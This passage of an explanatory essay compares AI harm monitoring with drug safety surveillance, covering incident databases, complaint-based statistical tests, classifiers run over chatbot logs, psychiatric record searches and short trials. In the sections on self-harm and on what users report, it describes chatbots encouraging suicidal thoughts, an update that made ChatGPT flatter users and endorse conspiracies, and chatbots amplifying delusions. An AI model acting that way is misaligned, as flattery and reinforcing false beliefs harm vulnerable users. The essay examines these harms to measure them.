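
A good record so far would be only weak reassurance. If such a disaster has a fixed probability *p* each year, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, a decade without disaster would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%.

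For such risks, people have to look for danger before any harm occurs, for example through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests, and warn that both tend to cover scenarios people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Pharmacovigilance is a good model for finding harms that accumulate, but not for preventing a disaster that must not happen even once.

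### What is easier to study than a drug

A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected a month's supply of Vioxx, but not whether the patient took it. A chatbot company can record the time and content of every message, so it has a much better measure of dose and purpose than any Vioxx researcher had. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for figures such as how much people use AI for therapy or medical questions. But usage logs leave out non-users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking "using only data from cigarette purchasers". Logs also do not normally show whether a user was later diagnosed with depression, so someone would have to link them to surveys or health records.

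Updates have known release dates, so researchers can treat them as natural experiments. Suppose researchers have health records for one million users of the chatbot. At a background rate of 1% a year, they would expect about 833 new cases a month, with typical random variation of about 29. If an update immediately raises the risk by 10%, the next month should bring about 917. Researchers would have to allow for seasonal changes and other events that month, and a harm that takes a year to develop would not appear in that month's count. If the company released the update to some users a few weeks before others, researchers could compare the two groups over the same weeks.

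The company could also choose at random who gets the update first, which would turn the release into a trial. Two groups of 163,000 would be enormous for a drug trial but would include only one in 300 of the chatbot's users. Participants would still have to agree to let researchers follow their health, and the trial would compare two versions of the chatbot rather than users with non-users. Even so, this is probably the most practical way to detect a 10% difference without confounding.

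Developers can also keep old versions of a chatbot and rerun them. If researchers suspect that an update made the chatbot more likely to encourage hopeless thoughts, they can give both versions the same conversations and compare the replies. This could identify a likely cause quickly, although it would not show how many people the replies had harmed.

A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for every user within days. If a harmful version caused 100,000 extra cases a year, an action lag of 45 months, the longest estimate for Vioxx, would mean 375,000 extra cases. Restoring the previous version after two weeks would limit the number to about 4,000. The same speed also makes a bad update more dangerous, because it can reach 100 million people before anyone has measured its effects, whereas Vioxx took more than five years to reach 80 million. The developer of a harmful open-weight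 model can publish a safer version but cannot make people who have already downloaded the old one switch.

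## What reports of AI harm can and cannot show

AI has no established counterpart to the FDA's database of suspected side effects. People who want to know which AI harms are growing mostly count news stories, which is a bit like estimating heart attacks among Vioxx users from newspaper reports. Two large collections of these stories tend to miss the same kinds of harm.

### Two databases built from news

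The AI Incident Database is a public website that relies on volunteers to submit articles about, for example, a chatbot giving dangerous advice. An editor then decides whether each article describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each, so its contents depend heavily on what those people happen to read.

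The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and uses software instead of volunteers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories.

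AIM held 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the AI Incident Database, but some of them are duplicates. The software works in four-day windows, so a death, a lawsuit and a settlement reported months apart may each become a separate incident.

The AI Incident Database describes its contents as "public incidents" rather than all known incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and its entry in an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved and make a record. That record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each step passed it, 1 in 64 would enter the database.

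Diffuse harms mostly fail at the second step. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, everyone knows the car was driverless. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such accidents with a credit-scoring system that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No applicant can see the pattern, no journalist writes about it, and the lender may replace the system before anyone discovers the problem. Dramatic events also generate more coverage per case. The AI Incident Database had 565 news reports for its 75 incidents involving self-driving cars.

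The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's stories into 14 themes and finds that some make up a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking share. But a theme's share can shrink just because journalists became more interested in something else. The OECD also notes that incidents are getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. Like disproportionality analysis of drug reports, these figures compare reports with other reports and don't account for exposure.

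### Checking the news against crash records

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where researchers can check news reports of AI harm against a better source. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report how many miles the cars drive each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used the collision records to test whether methods for tracking epidemics could extract a reliable trend from the AI Incident Database.

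Health agencies often have to track epidemics using late and incomplete case counts. The researchers borrowed the agencies' approach, correcting for reporting delays, dividing by exposure where they had data, and adjusting for changes in media attention. They then assigned each month to one of six phases, ranging from "No Evidenced Occurrence" through "Rapid Expansion" to "Rare and Mitigated".

If the news tracked the real collisions, the two sources should usually have been in the same phase. They agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa score of 0.06, barely above zero. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant match. The news database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state recorded collisions every month.

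The comparison is slightly unfair, because the news database includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The result is still discouraging, because crashes are among the most visible AI harms.

The researchers concluded that a model could not determine the phase from these counts, and proposed that expert panels interpret them instead. To demonstrate, they read the incident reports and identified when the companies Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped. This is useful, but it was not a blind test because they had already seen the crash records. They also acknowledged that their reading identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

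They then applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official record exists. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Their full set of rules classified the period since then as "Endemic and Mitigated". They changed this to "Endemic and Unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure had lastingly reduced the risk. The change may be right, but it was a judgment about policy rather than a result of the model.

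The paper describes its results as patterns of reporting rather than incident rates, calls its measures of exposure imperfect, and says other analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. It also gives an example of how easily such caveats get lost. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post about deepfake fraud, a *Guardian* headline called the post a "study". AIM collects some trend stories as well as individual cases, so an article about rising counts could itself add to AIM's count.

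### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues use incident counts only as a minimum. Their method begins with a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe (SORT). The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods.

They rank the evidence in four tiers. The best is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by an estimate combined from several partial sources and then by expert opinion. If the experts cannot agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an answer. Otherwise, the two trends place the harm in one of four categories:

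| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

National records show 537 self-driving car crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell by about 40%, from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The crash counts alone would have made the cars appear to be getting more dangerous.

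The method also makes it clear when the data are too poor to support a classification. It could not classify deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies, because attackers do not announce their attempts and many failed attacks go unreported.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main case is the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. It compares the number in 2024 with the number in 2025.

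An initial search of the AI Incident Database with a language model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model also estimated how many harms each entry described, and the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six described individual people and three described safety tests. The other three were composites, each covering many cases. The first was based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The second was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the third on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The second and third account for almost the entire increase.

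OpenAI's statement should probably not have counted as harm, because it concerned users who raised the subject, while the question was how the chatbot replied. Those conversations belong in the exposure estimate. The paper's procedure also calls for abstaining when either year has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two. The counts are too weak to show even a direction, but Mengesha and colleagues, who call them unrepresentative, still cite them as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

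Matching entries in AIM also rose sharply, from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Lawsuits and company disclosures made chatbot cases more visible in 2025, whether or not the cases were becoming more common. This resembles the stimulated reporting that followed the Vioxx withdrawal. Composite entries add a distortion that the Vioxx reports did not have, because a single news entry about a company's statistics can add thousands of harms to the total, while a doctor's report normally concerned one patient.

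The researchers instead based their main estimate on the number of Americans using chatbots each week. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation, because OpenAI reports that share of ChatGPT users sending messages that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

They then used OpenAI's ratings of how well its models replied in difficult conversations of this kind. From these they estimated that 60% of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The results were:

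| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an inadequate reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper inverts the fraction in the last calculation, printing it as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the error doesn't affect its conclusion. The final classification was "Mitigating", with medium confidence. A simulation gave this category a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". Those weights depend on error margins that the researchers set by rough judgment.

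The yearly totals also obscure a fall in estimated harm by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 243 million Americans were using chatbots weekly by that December. If 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week and 8% of replies were inadequate, there were about 126,000 harmful conversations a month, compared with a monthly average of 200,000 in 2024. So on the paper's assumptions, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the monthly figure had dropped below the 2024 average by the end of the year. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

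The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of inadequate replies, so the number of users cancels out of the harm per conversation. The apparent improvement therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The researchers also applied those ratings to every other company's chatbots, including the character apps popular with teenagers. Merck's Cardiovascular Card is a good reason to have someone outside OpenAI check these ratings.

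The case also measures bad replies rather than injuries, so even a perfect count of those replies would not show whether chatbot users harm themselves more often than comparable non-users.

### Finding a group with too many reports

Researchers could ask the people affected instead of relying on journalists. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it, including a user's family or a patient whose doctor uses the system. Someone would then combine the reports and act on the patterns.

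The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run this scheme. A developer could fix problems fastest but could also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside body could apply public pressure, but it would know little about how people use the system and might run out of money. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose making reports compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for everything else.

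We still couldn't calculate a rate of harm from voluntary reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this difficulty because it tests whether one group of users files more than its share of reports. Suppose people over 60 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but file 20% of the complaints about unfair refusals. They are then over-represented in the complaints by a factor of 2.

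That factor of 2 could reflect more harm or a greater willingness to complain, so the analyst has to assume a limit on the difference in willingness. If people over 60 file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average applicant, their relative risk is at least 2/1.25, or 1.6. This risk is relative to all applicants, not to people who never dealt with the bank. The reports cannot confirm the figure of 1.25.

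Reports arrive one at a time, so the test also has to allow for repeated looks at the data. In one version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group in question. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether people over 60 file more than 15% of reports, which is 1.5 times their share of applicants. If the gambler stakes the full dollar, each report from someone over 60 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85.

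If the true share is 15%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. The chance of turning $1 into $10 is then at most 10%, however long the betting continues. With 29 groups to test, the analyst raises the target to $290 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%. If people over 60 really file 30% of the reports, the gambler would typically reach $290 after about 80 reports. The actual test adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

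Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they arrived and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk.

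This is an impressive result from so few reports, but myocarditis after vaccination was a favourable case. The condition is rare in young people, and analysts knew to look for it because doctors had already published case reports.

The second test used real mortgage decisions but simulated complaints. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They divided about 183,000 refused applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three patterns of complaining. In the first, financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain. In the second, every refused applicant complained, and in the third, the applicants in the worst financial position complained most.

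With a threshold of 1.2 times a group's expected share, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on the pattern. The groups it flagged had true relative risks of about 1.65 to 1.70, so the disparities were real. With a threshold of 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints. A faster but less cautious test performed badly in one setting under the third pattern, where the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

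The simulation also shows that the assumption about reporting is a strong one. When everyone who was refused complained, one group filed 2.3 times as many complaints per unfair refusal as the average, but the study's thresholds allowed for a factor of 1.5 at most. The simulated applicants were also unusually likely to complain. Even the least likely reported 10% of the time, which is more than is typical for drug side effects.

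For diffuse harms, the choice of comparator is a bigger limitation. If a chatbot raised every group's risk of depression by 10%, each group's share of the reports would stay the same and the test would miss the harm. The test might also flag a harmless product. For example, older men would probably file more than their share of heart attack reports for any painkiller, because they have more heart attacks.

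### What real users report

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical appointment and write the doctor's notes. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors in a large American hospital system submitted through one such program. The program had 470 users and covered 50,123 appointments. Doctors commented on 467 of those appointments, or 0.93%.

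Only 55 doctors left comments, and one of them left 151, almost a third of the total. A cluster of 67 complaints about sleep medicine seems to have come largely from a single specialist. The cluster may simply reflect how diligently that doctor reported problems, but an analyst looking only at the totals might conclude that the scribe was particularly bad at sleep medicine.

The comments were still valuable. The largest cluster, 72 comments, concerned drug errors such as misspelled names and wrong doses. A doctor who has just told a patient to take 5 mg can see that a note listing a different dose is wrong, and the hospital can check the complaint without knowing the overall error rate. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signals that problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. Doctors may correct many errors without reporting them.

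Social media can provide a rougher kind of report. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from that Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or becoming attached to it, started to increase soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. A sequential monitoring method could have detected the change by October 2024, six months before the model's excessive flattery became a public controversy. The researchers tested the method on data they had already studied, so it could perform worse in real time.

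It detected a change in how people said they were using the product, which is closer to exposure than to harm. About a fifth of the posts on therapy described a positive effect. The share of posts also doesn't match the share of use. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints involved emotional support or attachment, although such uses made up about 2% of messages in an OpenAI study. The researchers take this gap as some evidence of how much these uses matter to people. It could also mean that people who lose a companion are more likely to post about it than people who lose a spreadsheet assistant. Either way, an alert in October 2024 would have been a good reason to start measuring users' mental health.

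### Which AI harms would stand out?

Reports are most useful when a person can see both the harm and its connection with the AI, as with wrong doses in medical notes and collisions with driverless cars. Both were also visible after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In their paper on individual reporting, Dai and colleagues suggest that social media worked unusually well in this case because the problem affected many kinds of user and produced funny or alarming examples that spread easily.

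Around the same time, people described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These accounts did not lead to a similarly quick fix. The problem was harder to correct than a bad update, and also harder to show in a screenshot.

A transcript may show a chatbot encouraging someone to harm themselves, which is a kind of evidence that Vioxx did not leave. One such transcript is reason enough to investigate how the chatbot replies to people in distress. But the transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, or how many other users the chatbot helped, so even a large collection of such transcripts would not reveal whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

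Biased lending falls in between. A refused applicant usually cannot tell whether the decision was unfair, but disproportionately many complaints from one group might reveal bias if the groups are similarly willing to complain.

Depression, loneliness and a gradual loss of skills are much more like heart attacks, since people rarely know what caused them. Take the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million users that raises the risk of a condition from 1% to 1.1% a year. If 1% of the users who developed the condition reported it, there would be 11,000 reports a year, compared with 10,000 for a harmless chatbot. But a harmless chatbot would also receive 11,000 if publicity raised the share of people reporting from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody could tell from the reports whether the increase came from publicity or from 100,000 extra cases.

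## What usage logs, health records and trials show about AI harm

Chatbot companies can search their logs for signs of harm, hospitals can search patients' notes, and researchers can run trials, all without waiting for someone to report a problem. By late 2026 each method had produced some results, but none had shown whether chatbot users become ill more often than they otherwise would. This was largely because the logs contain no diagnoses, the notes rarely mention chatbots, and the trials ended within a month or two.

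### How to search a million conversations

Paying people to read a company's logs is slow and exposes users' secrets to strangers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages in ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a tool called Clio that uses language models to read the logs.

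Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this approach on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed their moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. They call this "disempowerment potential".

A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for computer code, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe. The larger model then described the behaviour in the flagged conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions. A model summarized each group without quoting anyone, so the researchers could study the summaries without opening the conversations.

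A company's sampling method can change the rate of harm it measures. *Clio* (2024) describes two methods, one that samples whole conversations and one that samples the chatbot's replies and then looks up the conversations they came from. The second is more likely to pick long conversations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations encourages a delusion, and each of these has 50 replies while the rest have 5. Sampling conversations gives a rate of 0.1%, but sampling replies gives about 1%. Anyone who compares rates from two companies needs to know which method each one used.

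### What the companies found

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives only percentages. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, set them beside the 800 million weekly users that the company claimed at the time, which gives these totals:

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
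|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares were the same, that would mean 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others. But the shares may well have changed, since OpenAI has replaced its models several times and warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

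Anthropic's percentages refer to conversations, not people, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 came from a user who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use, so an average over all conversations is a poor guide to the rate among people who ask Claude for advice about their marriages.

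In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual among those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This is a serious problem for relying on users to report such harm, and a company that trains its chatbot to earn approval could make the harm worse.

The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't claim that the models caused it, because the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed too.

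### More false alarms than cases

Both companies depend on software to recognize very rare signs, so small error rates matter. Suppose 700 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, matching OpenAI's 0.07%. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,300 users. About 61% of its roughly 1,630 flags are therefore false alarms.

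An analyst who knows the two error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 1,630 people flagged per million, this gives 700 again. But the result depends heavily on the specificity, as the following table shows for a sensitivity of 90%:

| Assumed specificity | False alarms per million | Estimated true cases per million |
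|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 500 | 1,260 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 700 |
| 99.84% | 1,600 | 30 |

Very few tests of human behaviour have a specificity known to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. OpenAI acknowledges that even a highly accurate test for something this rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones, but it did not publish its classifier's error rates with the estimates. The 0.07% estimate could therefore be much too high or much too low.

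A better approach is to have clinicians review a random sample of the flagged users. If they reviewed 400 and found that 39% showed the signs, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, which is good enough. The cases the classifier missed are much harder to count. In this example, there are 70 among the 998,000 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to check about 140,000 people to find ten.

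Anthropic compared the model's ratings with those of human reviewers, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The researchers analysed about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality. Of these, 1,140 were rated severe, which suggests that about 6,000 were rated moderate. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth as many moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases.

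Classifiers are more useful for detecting changes. If the number of true cases rose by 10%, the number flagged would rise by only about 4%, because the false alarms would stay the same. Among 100 million users, that would still be about 6,300 more people flagged, while chance would typically change the total by only about 400. This works only if the classifier stays the same, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Companies should keep running the old classifier on new logs, even after they build a better one.

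Companies also use classifiers to decide when to call for help, where a missed case can be fatal. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report of such a failure in the same month that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use. A more sensitive classifier would catch more teenagers in danger but also alarm more parents without cause. The sensitivity that works best for sending alerts may not be suitable for estimating how common such cases are.

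### Why a sign in a chat is not an outcome

Even a perfect classifier would count only people who write certain things to a chatbot. A man who tells ChatGPT that his neighbours are stealing his thoughts may have had schizophrenia for years, or he may be writing a novel. If he is ill, the chatbot may make him worse or persuade him to see a doctor, and the log will often end before anyone could tell which.

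Some users would be ill whatever the chatbot did. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 345 people (0.29%) has schizophrenia, so a harmless chatbot with a billion typical users would have about 2.9 million with the condition. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is much lower, but that doesn't show its chatbot is harmless, because many people with schizophrenia will show no signs of it to a chatbot in a given week. Nobody knows what percentage of a harmless chatbot's users would show such signs.

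The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, which found that the share about mental health depends almost entirely on the definition used. The strictest of several definitions, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, gave 0.21%.

Harm may also build up too slowly to show in a single conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people even though the chatbot never writes anything obviously unsafe. Anthropic's study rated each conversation separately, so it would have counted 20 mild conversations with the same person as mild even if that person ended up convinced of a conspiracy.

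Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring comment.

The researchers consider these figures a likely minimum, because most people who regret a decision don't return to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable, although false alarms would inflate the figures. The first figure amounts to about 720 conversations, and the model looked for such signs only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe. If it checked about 7,200 of those, it would have had to wrongly flag about 10% of them to produce the whole figure by mistake. If it had checked all 1.5 million conversations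 directly, an error rate of about 0.05% would have been enough, so the two-stage search was a good choice.

These are the closest thing to outcome data in published logs. But like the transcripts in incident reports, they don't show what the users would have done without the chatbot.

### Searching psychiatric notes

Unlike usage logs, health records contain diagnoses, but they rarely mention chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the psychiatric records of a Danish region with about 1.4 million inhabitants. The records covered 53,974 patients and 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The group looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and two of the researchers read every matching note.

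The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients. For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total. This matches OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, since the patient figure covers harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years and OpenAI's covers signs of illness among all users in a week.

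Nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots, so the share of users who were harmed cannot be calculated. Only 0.23% of patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, but the true share of users must have been far higher. In the United States, nearly one-fifth of people aged 12 to 21 said that they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. The Danish clinicians did not systematically ask patients about chatbots, and they were probably more likely to record use that worried them. The 38 harmful and 32 helpful cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

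Notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time. Aarhus University accepts in *New research*, its announcement of the findings, that part of this increase probably reflects greater awareness among staff. This is a mild version of the stimulated reporting that followed the Vioxx withdrawal.

Zachary Bergson and colleagues ran a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 patients received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The earlier preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that three raters read the notes. They found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI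 but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 whose interactions with AI were neutral.

The Danish rate, which includes every kind of harm, is five times higher than the Tennessee rate. The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.020%, which is close to the Tennessee figure given such small numbers.

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case, using categories from a paper in *The Lancet* described in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). A chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of the delusion, or its object. The raters chose "amplifier" in 18 of the 28 cases, "object" in 6, and "catalyst" only rarely. If they were right, most of these patients were already becoming ill. But calling a chatbot an amplifier means guessing how ill the patient would have been without it, and nobody has clinically validated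 the rating system.

Two other findings from Tennessee are weaker than they look. First, 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model known for flattery, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period came after that date, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The 8 extra cases are weak evidence about GPT-4o's effect, because many more people were using chatbots by then and doctors had begun to hear about AI psychosis. Second, 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. One of the researchers suggests that people in the early stages may be especially vulnerable, but the difference could also arise because first episodes tend to occur in young people, who use chatbots more.

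A better study would start by asking every patient about chatbot use. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked consecutive patients at a German outpatient clinic over six months. Asking the same questions of comparable people without the illness would make this a case-control study, like the California study of Vioxx.

Such a study could be small. Parikh and colleagues report that 57% of American adults use generative AI for at least one personal purpose. If the same share of controls did, about 400 new patients and 400 controls would be enough to detect 50% higher odds of illness among users. Detecting 10% higher odds would take about 7,100 of each, far fewer than the 163,000 per group that a one-year trial would need for a condition that affects 1% of people. Confounding would remain the main problem, and patients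 who had read about AI psychosis might be more likely to remember and mention their chatbot use.

### What a four-week trial can detect

Randomized trials control for confounding only in the factors that investigators assign at random. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

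The assigned conditions had mixed and mostly small effects. Compared with text, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence.

The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond a small daily minimum, so time spent was not randomized, and lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so like VIGOR it could compare products but could not show whether all of them were harmful.

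It was also small. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as loneliness, the number of people needed per group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores. When Facebook spread through American colleges, it worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, according to Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022). An effect of that size would take about 2,200 people per group to detect.

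An average change of 0.085 standard deviations can matter a great deal at the extreme. If scores follow a bell curve and the worst 1% of people count as ill, worsening everyone's score by that amount raises the share who are ill to 1.25%, a 25% increase in cases.

Scales can therefore make trials much smaller. The 10% increase discussed earlier, from 1% to 1.1%, would require the average score to shift by only about 0.036 standard deviations. A trial could detect that shift with about 12,000 people per group, instead of the 163,000 needed when counting cases. This reduction depends on the chatbot affecting everyone slightly. If it severely harms a few people and has no effect on most others, the average will barely move, and investigators will have to count cases.

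Later trials have been larger or somewhat longer. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people in total and varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, and extensive use brought no clear benefit to mental health. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, over eight weeks in 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those given Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. This is good evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can help, but people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

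None of these trials could have detected a harm that takes a year to develop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls the science on chatbots and mental health complex. Legis1 notes in its summary of the report that much of the research is short-term. Parikh and colleagues compare such experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

### Releasing a feature in stages

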